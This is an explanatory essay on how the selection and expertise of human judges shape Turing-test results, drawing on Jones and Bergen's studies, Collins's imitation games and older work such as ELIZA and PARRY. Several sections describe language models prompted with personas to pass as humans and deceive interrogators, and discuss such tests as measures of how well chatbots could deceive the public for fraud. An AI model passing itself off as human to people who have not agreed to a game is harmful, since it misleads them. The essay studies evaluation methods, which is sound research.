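# How the Choice and Skill of Human Judges Shape the Results of Conversational AI Tests

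## What a conversational test is and what its judges do

In a conversational test of artificial intelligence (AI), people talk with a computer system, or read what it wrote, and then judge it. They may have to decide whether the replies came from a person or a program, or which of two answers is better. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Most other tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that a computer can mark. A conversation has no answer key, so a person has to judge the replies, and the score depends on that person as well as on the system.

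That person is the judge, though a second AI system can do the job instead. A judge who also asks the questions is called an interrogator, and the human or machine that answers them is called a witness.

### Four formats

Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there are various Turing-like tests rather than a single Turing test, and that only some of them follow Turing's 1950 rules. The differences matter here because the rules determine what a judge sees and which verdicts the judge can give.

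In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is "human" or "machine". Turing described a version of this in a 1952 radio broadcast, with a jury asking the questions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he worried that jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a modern version with 500 participants hired through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research studies. Each participant played one round, either as a human witness or as an interrogator. Each interrogator questioned either a human witness or one of three programs: OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Both GPT models were given a persona prompt, meaning instructions to play a human character,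 here a young person who wrote very little, used slang and didn't take the game too seriously. After five minutes of typed chat, the interrogator gave a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason.

In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and says which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2026) also ran this format, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Their interrogators had a split screen with a conversation on each side, and neither witness could see the other's conversation. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the interrogators also knew that exactly one of the two was an AI. In the five-minute version, 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers played eight rounds each, half as interrogator and half as human witness. The median game lasted only 4.2 minutes and 8 messages, but the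 judge had a real person there for comparison. In a two-party test, Jones and Bergen point out, the judge can only compare the witness with a mental picture of how people behave.

A judge who works from a transcript cannot follow up a suspicion, because the conversation is already over and the original interrogator chose the questions. Jones and Bergen's 2024 paper lets readers try this with four of its games, and gives the answers in a footnote. In one game, the interrogator was 100% confident that GPT-4 was human because it "Took a while ti Google Addis ababa". In another, the interrogator was 100% confident that a real human was an AI, partly because the person wouldn't say where they grew up. The clear advantage of transcripts is that any number of judges can read the same conversation, so any disagreement must come from differences between the judges.

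A preference vote involves no human witness. A judge sees two AI answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer, and the organizers combine many votes to rank the systems. There is no hidden fact for the judge to get right or wrong, so the organizers can count how often judges chose system A over system B, but they need some other standard of a good answer to count how often judges were correct.

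### Counting the verdicts

Imagine 100 three-party games with the same machine. The judges pick the real human in 60 of them and the machine in 40. The machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge took it for the human, is 40%. Judge accuracy is 60%. The two figures always add up to 100%, because every game ends in one choice between two witnesses. (Usage varies in the literature: the abstract of the 2026 paper has "pass rate" for what is here the win rate.)

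Chance in this format is 50%, because a judge who guesses between the two witnesses will pick the machine half the time. A judge who always picks the left-hand side of the screen will also score 50%, so long as the software places the machine left or right at random. Even a judge who thinks that everyone online is a bot must call one of the witnesses human. A win rate well below 50% over many games therefore means that the judges could spot the machine. Surprisingly, the rate can also be well above 50%. In the five-minute games of Jones and Bergen, OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% when prompted to adopt a persona. Guessing doesn't produce a rate that high, so the judges must have noticed some difference between the witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion about which one was human.

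Two-party tests need a different count. Imagine 100 conversations, half with a machine and half with a person:

| Witness | Judge says "human" | Judge says "machine" | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (50 conversations) | 27 | 23 | 54% |
| Human (50 conversations) | 34 | 16 | 68% |

The pass rate is the share of conversations in which judges call a given witness human, whether the witness is a machine or a person. Accuracy counts correct verdicts on both machines and humans. Judges correctly labelled 23 machines and 34 humans, so 57 of the 100 verdicts were right.

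The top row alone doesn't show whether 54% is a good score for the machine, because a pass rate also depends on how readily judges call any witness human. Suppose trusting judges called nine witnesses in ten human regardless of what they read. The machine and the humans would both pass 90% of the time. If suspicious judges instead said "human" three times in ten, again regardless of what they read, both pass rates would be 30%. The machine would score much higher with the trusting judges, even though neither group had told machine from human at all. The gap between the machine's pass rate and the human one shows whether judges could tell them apart.

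The 2024 experiment shows how much the result depends on the criterion for passing. GPT-4's pass rate was 54%, against 67% for the human witnesses and 22% for ELIZA. Jones and Bergen set the threshold at 50%, reasoning that interrogators do no better than chance at that rate, and concluded that GPT-4 had passed. But the humans' pass rate was significantly higher than GPT-4's (p = 0.017), so as a group the judges did respond to a real difference between the two. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) had reported similar rates a year earlier, with 49.7% for its best version of GPT-4 and 66% for humans.

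The 50% line also looks weak in this format because the odds of meeting a human need not be even. Interrogators in the 2024 experiment met one of four kinds of witness at random, three of them programs, so only about one conversation in four had a human witness. Someone guessing in line with those odds would have said "human" 25% of the time. Two-party judges generally don't know the odds, so how often they guess "human" by chance depends on their own leaning. Jones and Bergen more or less concede this in the 2026 paper, where they write that a model that does well in a two-party test might be easily mistaken for a human, whereas one that reaches 50% in a three-party test is indistinguishable from one.

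Real people pass only two times in three. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because judges' expectations of AI have risen. When programs were poor, anyone who made sense was obviously a person, but as people come to expect more of programs, they start to mistake humans for machines. If that is right, the human pass rate will change over the years and differ between groups of judges, so evaluators can't rely on a figure from someone else's experiment. Critics have faulted the two-party format for lacking a control, a human to compare the machine against. Rapaport answers that judges' experience of other people serves as an implicit control. That is true, but it doesn't give evaluators a number. Putting human witnesses through the same test with the same judges gives them a human pass rate to compare with the machine's.

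### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

In the game Turing described in 1950, a man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator (C) sits in another. They communicate by typed messages so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, may ask them anything, and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

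That question sets a scoring rule with no fixed percentage. If interrogators decide wrongly in 35 of 100 games with the man, a machine matches him by causing the same number of errors in 100 games. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, holds that the man–woman game is part of the procedure for scoring the test, and that readers who treat it as a distraction have missed the point. Scoring methods vary, however. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists accounts based on the comparison with the man–woman game, accounts based on whether the machine does better than chance at passing for the human, and accounts that use numbers from a different passage of the paper. It adds that Turing never specified how long a game should last or how many games to play.

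Several pages later, Turing turns to his own beliefs. He predicts that in about fifty years, around 2000, computers will play the game so well that an "average interrogator" will have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He calls such beliefs conjectures, which are useful because they suggest lines of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* insists that this forecast is separate from the test, in which the percentage and the length of questioning can be adjusted. Turing fixed them only for his prediction. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment (2024)* also lists the forecast separately from the question of whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often when a machine takes part.

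The 30% pass mark comes from the forecast that interrogators would be right 70% of the time, and so wrong 30% of the time. The 1999 paper *What Next?* makes it an engineering goal to build a computer system that wins the game at least 30% of the time. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) describes the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, as a prize for making that part of the forecast come true. Claims in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test were based on it fooling 33% of the judges.

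A 30% pass mark is hard to defend. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) calls it too low, and Jones and Bergen call it arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success. If a machine scores exactly 30% in 100 three-party games, judges identify it correctly 70 times. Judges guessing at random would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of doing at least that well, so judges with that record can clearly tell the machine from the human. In a two-party test, 30% becomes a pass rate, which means little without the humans' pass rate for comparison, as with the suspicious judges above. Turing also wrote about an average interrogator's chances, which a small panel on a single day can hardly establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to the 2014 result and to others like it.

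### ELIZA and the credulous judge

An older worry about the test is that people are too easily impressed. The usual example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA has no model of what a conversation is about. It looks for key words in what the user types and applies simple rules to produce a reply, often by turning the user's sentence into a question. In its best-known script, DOCTOR, it plays a psychotherapist, for whom answering with a question seems natural. Users still treated it as though it understood them, and the tendency to credit even very simple programs with human qualities is now called the ELIZA effect.

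The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that fooling ordinary observers is not the same as passing Turing's test. People who used Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had no particular reason to be on their guard, whereas an interrogator in Turing's game knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and is trying to find out which. The encyclopedia is replying to critics who conclude that the test is too easy, because a judge who sees a mind in ELIZA will see one anywhere.

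Forewarned judges mostly catch ELIZA, but it still had a pass rate of 22% in the two-party test of 2024 and a win rate of 23% in the five-minute three-party games. Some of the judges it fooled may have been gullible or inattentive, but many had reasons. One judge chose ELIZA because "they were sarcastic", another because "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges expected AI systems to be polite and helpful, and a crude program from the 1960s did not fit that expectation. GPT-4o, a far more capable model from OpenAI, had a win rate of only 21% in the same three-party games when it ran without a persona prompt.

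Jones and Bergen point out that a system might do well in the test because it imitates people expertly or because the interrogators are very credulous. By 2026 they had gone further, arguing that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of what humans are like, or fails to fit the judge's idea of a machine, rather than measuring humanlikeness directly. A win rate of 50% could come from a superb imitation and alert judges, or from a passable imitation and judges who asked about the weather and then guessed, so the rate alone doesn't show how much of the result is due to the machine and how much to the judges.

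## Deciding whose judgement the test is about

The claim an evaluator wants to make determines who should judge. Bank customers are the right judges for a test of whether a chatbot could deceive bank customers, but a test of whether it can be distinguished from a human needs expert judges, such as AI researchers. A chatbot that fools the customers but not the researchers is a danger to customers, even though it is distinguishable from a human. Much of the disagreement over lay and expert judges comes from people having different claims in mind.

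### The case for lay judges

Turing said that the jurors "should not be expert about machines", a condition Rapaport quotes from the radio broadcast in which Turing described the jury version of the test. The broadcast, a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, was published as Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). Each jury has to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

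This is better evidence of whom Turing wanted than the "average interrogator" of 1950, who appears only in his forecast. But it excludes just one kind of expertise. A barrister who catches out witnesses for a living could sit on Turing's jury. Nor did Turing restrict the questions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said in the same broadcast that a judge could ask "anything", and that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. He evidently didn't think that a lay jury would be a pushover. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that his 1950 test disallows the trick questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots, which is hard to square with "anything".)

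A report that Turing wrote in 1948 suggests a reason for keeping experts out. In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot points to a passage where Turing says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Someone who has found out the rules of its behaviour will feel little temptation to see intelligence in it, while someone else may well do so. Turing then describes an experiment in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a chess program that a human operator works through on paper, and may find it hard to tell which. On this view, an expert on machines could mark a machine down simply because he understands it. That is a guess about Turing's motive, but it fits the 1952 condition well.

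Proudfoot goes further and reads Turing as holding that whether a machine thinks depends partly on how interrogators respond to it, so there is no fact about its intelligence independent of any observer. If she is right, a more expert judge doesn't measure the same thing more accurately. Readers who believe that a machine either thinks or doesn't, regardless of how anyone responds to it, will find this hard to accept and will have less reason to prefer lay judges.

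One reason to use lay judges is practical and doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out that the skills that make chatbots useful also serve fraud and political manipulation, and that evaluators have no established method for measuring how well a chatbot can deceive. They suggest using the imitation game as a warning signal. A fraudster's chatbot has to deceive the general public, few of whom know much about language models, so a test of that danger needs judges like them. A test with specialist judges would probably underestimate the danger.

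Victims of fraud, however, like the first users of ELIZA, usually have no reason to be on their guard. Rapaport notes that people now act as judges without realising it, for example when they accept the AI-written summary at the top of a Google search as they would accept an answer from a knowledgeable person. A machine that fools lay judges who are looking out for it will presumably also fool people who aren't, but a machine that those judges catch may still fool people who don't know they are being tested.

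### The case for experts

People who want expert judges start from a different question, namely whether anyone can tell the machine from a human. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The test is about whether a machine is distinguishable from a human.
2. People with enough knowledge often see differences that other people miss.
3. So when laypeople fail to tell two things apart, the two things may still be distinguishable.
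4. The best evidence that they are indistinguishable is therefore the failure of the most knowledgeable judges.

The standard illustration, about two thousand years old, comes from Cicero's dialogue *On Academic Scepticism*. The speaker Lucullus defends the possibility of knowledge against sceptics who say that some things are impossible to tell apart. He replies that chicken farmers can tell apart eggs that seem identical to most people. Most people's failure to do so therefore shows a limit of their own ability, not that the eggs are indistinguishable.

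The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A child acting as judge might see the word "sneetches" in a reply, recognize it from Dr. Seuss, and decide that the writer is human, without knowing how rarely adults use the word. Nobody would conclude much about the machine from that. Similarly, if only researchers were allowed to use language models, and a machine fooled everyone except them, it would be odd to call the machine indistinguishable from a human, because a whole group of people could still tell the difference.

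Suppose, as a third case, that developers froze their models but the public went on using them. Win rates would probably fall from year to year as people learned the models' habits, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. Because the models would not have changed, the fall would mean that their earlier success had depended partly on the judges' inexperience. Rapaport's example of a time traveller from the distant past, who would almost certainly take a language model to be intelligent, relies on the same idea.

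On this argument, evaluators should recruit people who know AI systems well, encourage them to read up beforehand, and tell them about their mistakes so that they improve.

The argument is sound as far as the third step, since lay people's failure to tell two things apart doesn't show that the two are indistinguishable. The last step is harder to apply, because the evaluator has to know who the experts are. An evaluator can easily check a chicken farmer's skill by marking the eggs. But a person who builds language models may never have practised questioning one, and only measurement can show whether such people judge better than others. Rapaport also separates expertise about computers from expertise about the nature of intelligence, and a philosopher of mind who knows a lot about intelligence might still be bad at spotting a chatbot.

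Fooling experts isn't conclusive either. Rapaport quotes the AI researcher Roger Schank, who held that experts' failure to tell an imitation from the real thing is little more than "a statement of the competence of the experts". The argument about laypeople also applies to experts who don't know enough to tell the difference.

### Are people too easily fooled?

The usual complaint against lay judges, long made about ELIZA, is that fooling people is no achievement. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus extends this complaint to Eugene Goostman and to GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt. He thinks none of these systems is anywhere near as intelligent as "naive audiences" might suppose.

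In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI. One of their reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the test tries to confirm a null hypothesis, in this case that there is no difference between the behaviour of machines and humans. An experiment can fail to find a difference because there isn't one, or because the people looking for it didn't look hard enough or asked the wrong questions. Hayes and Ford concluded that the test really measures how well humans can recognise impostors.

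The philosopher Keith Gunderson made an older objection in 1964. He thought that a machine might succeed in the game for reasons other than intelligence, and that success would be only one example of what intelligent beings can do. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. Less gullible judges wouldn't satisfy him, because they would still be watching a single kind of performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that conversation draws on many abilities, including arithmetic, knowledge of the rules of games and a basic grasp of politics. That seems right, but only if the judges ask about such things rather than spending five minutes on the weather.

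How much gullible judges distort a test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. They badly undermine a claim that a machine is intelligent or indistinguishable from a human. But if the claim is that a chatbot can deceive the public, gullibility is part of what the evaluator is trying to measure, and a panel without any gullible members would give the wrong answer.

Lay judges can also do very well. Temtsin and colleagues applied a stricter version of Turing's 1952 condition to their human–machine games, barring anyone with a background in computer science or philosophy, though Turing didn't mention philosophers. Their interrogators, from a university in New Zealand, could question a human and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked, and 36 of 37 identified the machine correctly. The researchers also ran Turing's man–woman game, barring people with expertise in psychology, and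 only 16 of 37 interrogators answered correctly.

So people without relevant expertise did almost perfectly at one task and no better than chance at the other. This suggests that lay judges can spot machines in some cases, though it doesn't prove that they are good at it in general. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model when the study appeared in August 2026, and it was told to answer formally in at most two sentences, which may have made it easier to spot. GPT-4.5, with a different persona, had fooled most of the undergraduates and online workers in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

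### The endlessly rising standard

Hayes and Ford's point about null results is also a problem for tests that use expert judges. If a critic can always say that the judges didn't look hard enough, replacing laypeople with AI researchers doesn't end the argument. The critic can ask for better researchers, then for researchers with a week to prepare, and so on until the machine has to fool every possible judge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their objection, there is then "no stable endpoint of enquiry".

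Cicero saw the same difficulty with the eggs. He asks whether, if he stamped a hundred wax seals with one ring, Lucullus would have to find a ring-maker who could tell them apart, as he had found a chicken farmer who could tell eggs apart. This reply applies even more strongly to the frozen-models argument. If a machine passes only when the public could never learn to recognise it, no test can show that a machine has passed, because the judges who might recognise it in ten years aren't available yet.

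Very skilled judges may also find differences that have nothing to do with thinking. Robert French argued in 1990 that the right questions would always expose a machine. People recognise a word faster when a related word comes just before it, so an interrogator with data on human reaction times could look for that pattern. French also suggested asking witnesses to rate made-up names. He thought English speakers would agree that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear and that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is doubtful that more than a few expert interrogators would think of such questions. At least one of its authors also considers "Flugly" an entirely inappropriate name for a teddy bear, so an expert who relied on French's question might have mistaken that author for a machine.

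The encyclopedia's answer to Hayes and Ford is that Turing's test calls for ordinary judges in order to exclude irrelevant ways of identifying the machine. This answer works if the claim is about intelligence, since reaction times to pairs of words aren't a sign of thought. It doesn't help someone who claims that nobody can tell the machine from a human, because any reliable difference, however trivial, counts against that claim.

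One way to stop the standard rising is to apply it to people as well. According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing's basic message in 1952 was that we shouldn't set the bar higher for computers than for people. Some expert judges do set it higher. Rapaport describes an "incredulous" judge, an AI expert who in effect compares the machine with an "ideally" intelligent human, one with most or all of the features that experts associate with intelligence. Many real people would fail that comparison. If the same experts also judge real people under the same conditions, the evaluator can at least see whether they are demanding more than humans can deliver.

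Another way is to give up the idea of a final panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats success in the game as evidence whose strength depends on the amount of questioning, the skill of the interrogator and of the human witness, and the number of games. A machine that does well in many long games with skilled participants has a much stronger claim to intelligence than one that wins a single short game against beginners. An evaluator can then report that 40 specialists with an hour each failed to identify the machine, and anyone who knows of better specialists can try them. The claim that nobody can tell is always provisional, because a single successful panel would refute it however many had failed before.

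### Hard questions for ordinary readers

Some people call a Turing test "adversarial" when the judges are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine. The term doesn't specify who the judges should be. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches a protocol that calls for at least 30 judges from the educated general population, with no AI expertise required. A separate group of three to five interrogators writes the questions.

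The judges read answers from panels of either four humans or three humans and one AI system. Before the judges see the answers, an AI model from a different developer evens out their formatting and style. The judges then rank the answers, score them for qualities such as originality and clarity of reasoning, and mark any they think came from an AI.

The author chooses such judges because the test is supposed to measure the AI's "cognitive output quality", not the judges' skill at detection. People who can recognise a well-reasoned answer suit that purpose, whether or not they know the habits of chatbots. But the pass rule doesn't measure quality. The system passes if judges do not identify it as an AI significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than they mistake humans for AIs in the all-human panels. A system could therefore pass with dull answers, or fail because its excellent answers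 gave it away. The author foresees the second possibility and proposes to record it.

The rule also brings back the problem of null results. Suppose 30 judges each gave one verdict, and 11 of them flagged the AI, while 6 in 30 flagged a typical human. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the AI would pass, but it would fail if there were ten times as many judges and the proportions stayed the same.

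Still, the division of labour is a good idea, because skilled people do the probing and the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's familiarity with chatbots. A pass would support the claim that educated readers can't pick out this system's answers to hard questions once the style has been evened out. It wouldn't show that the system could deceive the same people in a live chat, where they could see its style and ask follow-up questions.

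### Matching judges to claims

Testing some claims requires expertise in a subject other than AI. Turing observed that people already play the game without the human comparison and call it *viva voce*, an oral examination that tests whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Rapaport's modern example is the defence of a dissertation. The examiners need to know the subject, but they don't need to know anything about machines.

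The same applies to a system meant to stand in for a member of a profession. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions Turing-style tests of whether computer diagnosis of radiographic images is reliable. Patients can judge whether a report sounds like a doctor's, but only a radiologist can judge whether a competent radiologist might have written it. Even radiologists can agree on a report that is plausible but wrong, so the evaluator also needs cases where the correct diagnosis is known.

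Strangers are nearly useless as judges of whether a system can stand in for a particular person, however much they know about AI. They can say whether the replies seem human, but not whether the person would have given them. A sister or an old colleague would know, and could ask about things they had done with the person. Ideally, the real person would answer the same questions so that the judges could compare the answers.

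| Claim | Judges who match it | What their verdicts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The system can deceive ordinary users | People like those users, with no special knowledge of AI | Whether experts would catch it |
| Nobody can tell the system from a human | The most skilled judges available, with time to prepare and feedback on their mistakes | Whether better judges would succeed |
| The system can stand in for a member of a profession | Members of that profession, who compare it with real colleagues | Whether its answers are correct |
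| The system can stand in for one particular person | People who know that person well, who compare it with the real person | Whether it could imitate anyone else |

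## Choosing the pool of judges

An evaluator who wants ordinary people as judges could reasonably choose undergraduates or paid online workers, who are both easy to recruit. Jones and Bergen used both in their three-party study, and the two groups gave quite different answers about one of the machines.

### The same model in front of two pools

The study came out as a preprint in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The students, who came from UC San Diego, and the Prolific workers played separate sets of five-minute games against six machine witnesses. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, each appeared in two versions. One had the persona prompt. The other had a plain prompt which, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, simply told the model that it was taking part in a Turing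 test. GPT-4o (without a persona) and ELIZA were there as weaker systems for comparison. UC San Diego gives these win rates for the two pools together:

| Machine witness | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

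With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both pools, so a reader who saw only one of them would still conclude that it had fooled the judges. For LLaMA with the same kind of prompt, the pool matters a great deal:

| Judges | Games | Judge picked LLaMA | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 139 | 90 | 65% | 35% |
| Students | 108 | 49 | 45% | 55% |
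| Both pools | 247 | 139 | 56% | 44% |

The published figure is the 56% in the bottom row, which UC San Diego describes as statistically indistinguishable from the humans LLaMA was up against. Neither pool alone produced a similar result. Prolific workers took LLaMA for the human almost two times in three, a rate that guessing would produce in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 139 games. The students leaned slightly the other way, but judges who were guessing would choose LLaMA as the human 49 times or fewer in about one in five sets of 108 games. The students' result therefore shows only that they didn't share the Prolific workers' strong tendency to get the answer wrong, not that they could spot LLaMA.

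If both pools had the same underlying win rate, chance would produce a gap of 19 points or more in roughly one comparison in 400. That calculation treats every game as independent, but each judge played several, so the true odds are probably less extreme. LLaMA also looks like an unusual case. UC San Diego says that the students did only "slightly better overall", so changing the pool is unlikely to shift every system's result by 19 points.

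### What the average hides

A combined win rate is an average of the pools' separate rates, weighted by the number of games each pool played. Prolific workers judged 139 of LLaMA's 247 games, which happens to be 56% of them, and students judged the other 44%:

0.56 × 65% + 0.44 × 45% ≈ 56%

Those weights reflect how many people the researchers recruited from each place, and a different recruiting budget would have given a different headline. To find where the combined rate crosses 50%, let *w* be the share of games with Prolific judges and use the rates before rounding:

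64.7*w* + 45.4(1 − *w*) = 50

This gives *w* ≈ 0.24. If the win rate in each pool stayed the same, LLaMA's estimated overall win rate would be above 50% whenever more than about 24% of the games had Prolific judges. With 200 student games and 50 Prolific games, it would have been 49%, and the obvious conclusion would have been that judges couldn't tell LLaMA from a person. With the same model and the same two pools of judges, but 50 student games and 200 Prolific games, it would have been 61%, and people would have written that LLaMA seemed more human than humans.

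An average is still useful if its weights match the population that the claim is about. If a quarter of a service's users were students, an evaluator could weight the student result by a quarter. But the recruits in this study weren't a sample of any such population, so the two separate rates are more informative than the 56% average. The pool also matters when comparing studies. In a later replication with 15-minute games, played entirely by new Prolific participants, LLaMA again had a win rate of 56%. The fair comparison is with the earlier Prolific rate of 65%, not with the earlier average, which included students.

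### Why the pools may have differed

The experiment can't establish that students are better judges than Prolific workers, because other things changed along with the judges.

Jones and Bergen also used different prompts in the two studies, so the Prolific workers faced a LLaMA with somewhat different instructions. This could account for some of the 19 points.

The human witnesses changed too, since students compared LLaMA with fellow students and Prolific workers compared it with other Prolific workers. Researchers at UC San Diego suggest that the students had more "common ground" to draw on in their questions, such as shared experiences and details of campus life. A student could ask about a campus building and expect a real student to know it, but Prolific workers had no shared place to ask about. The students may also have come across as more human, in which case even an unskilled judge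 would have picked them more often.

A crossed design would separate these explanations. Students and Prolific workers would each judge games with student witnesses and games with Prolific witnesses, and the prompt would stay fixed. If the students lost their advantage when the human witness came from Prolific, common ground would be the likely explanation. If they kept it, they would probably have some more general skill.

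Jones and Bergen had a similar problem in their earlier two-party work. They repeated that experiment with undergraduates but also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, so a change in the pass rate could come from either the model or the judges.

### Collins's imitation game

If common ground does explain the students' result, they did better because of what they knew about the people they were judging. Sociologists were studying judges of this kind long before there were language models to test. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, was running imitation games between people in the late 1980s. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), he was "fruitlessly trying to prove" that women would be better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women. His failure is a reason not to assume that members of a group will be the best at spotting impostors, even though it sounds obvious.

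Collins later tied the game to what he calls interactional expertise, the ability to talk like a specialist without being able to do a specialist's work. People acquire it by spending a long time in conversation with specialists. A person who can do the work is a contributory expert. In 2004, Collins and his colleague Robert Evans began using the game to test for interactional expertise, first with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. *Expertise revisited I* describes the design of these early attempts as "noisy" and inefficient.

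The game has three players: a judge, a pretender and a non-pretender. *The Modified Imitation Game* explains the set-up with a study of blindness, in which the players sat apart and exchanged text messages. In the "identify" condition, the judge and the non-pretender were blind, and a sighted person pretended to be blind. In the "chance" condition, the judge and the non-pretender were sighted, and a blind person pretended to be sighted. The names reflect the results the researchers expected. Blind people talk with sighted people all their lives and learn how they describe seeing, so a sighted judge should do little better than chance. Few sighted people have spent as much time talking with blind people, so a blind judge should usually identify the pretender.

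Collins also took the test himself. He had studied gravitational wave physics as a sociologist for many years, without doing any of the physics, and claimed interactional expertise in it. According to *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, a physicist in the field sent seven technical questions by email, through an intermediary, to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing one set was Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

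The nine judges were about the most expert available, and none of them identified Collins as the sociologist. But they couldn't ask their own questions, and the organizers had banned mathematical ones, which were presumably the quickest way to expose him. The result supports the claim that Collins could talk like a gravitational-wave physicist, but it doesn't show that he could work on the detector.

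Researchers in this tradition score the game with an identification ratio, which Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, define as:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, 0 at chance level and −1 if every judge is wrong. For Collins's game it is (0 − 2)/9, or about −0.22. Segersven and Henttonen count a verdict as undecided when the judge gives it the lowest of four confidence ratings. A win rate would count such a verdict as a full vote for one witness or the other. Under win-rate rules, Collins's seven undecided physicists would have had to guess, and with only nine judges the outcome would have been mostly luck.

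The more important difference from the usual Turing test is what a result means. Segersven and Henttonen describe passing as a relation between the imitator's fluency and the judges' ability to find criteria that separate members from outsiders. Judges catch the imitator when their criteria are better than the imitator's fluency. They mention earlier research in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Those players had grown up in Finland and must have been fluent by almost any standard, but the judges still had criteria that caught them.

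On this view, it is a mistake to look for LLaMA's "real" win rate somewhere between 45% and 65%. The students' common ground confounds any test of whether students are generally better judges, but judges in Collins's game are supposed to use that kind of shared knowledge. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot could pass as a UC San Diego student should want judges who know the campus. The view is easy to abuse, though, because researchers can explain any result after the fact by saying that the machine's fluency did or did not exceed the judges' criteria. The view becomes testable when researchers say in advance which pool will do better, as Segersven and Henttonen did when they wrongly predicted that Finnish judges would catch a language model.

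### Climbers and psychiatrists

In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) had rock climbers question OpenAI's ChatGPT-4. The climbers could ask anything they thought would distinguish it from a fellow climber. ChatGPT passed in several areas of climbing talk but fell short on experience, particularly bodily experience. Segersven and Henttonen add that it was fluent in the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about topics such as fear and the discipline of training.

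This pilot study tested a model that is now well out of date, so it provides little evidence about whether judges would detect a current system. It is more useful as a guide to choosing judges. A judge who had never climbed could ask what it feels like to be frightened on a rock face, but would have trouble recognising a false answer, whereas the climbers could compare the answer with their own experience.

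Collins's work suggests adding, as a control, a third witness who has spent years among climbers without ever climbing. If the climbers accepted that person and rejected ChatGPT, the machine would have failed because it hadn't learned enough about how climbers talk about fear, and more text might fix that. If they rejected both, talking convincingly about climbing would seem to require having climbed. The two outcomes would lead to different predictions about later models.

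Expert judges did much worse in a famous early test. In the early 1970s Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, built PARRY, a program that simulated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. It had a crude model of the patient's beliefs and a strategy for conversation, which made it a more serious program than ELIZA. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) treated resemblance to real patients as the way to check the simulation. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf asked psychiatrists and computer scientists to tell transcripts of PARRY from transcripts of paranoid patients. Neither group could do it correctly.

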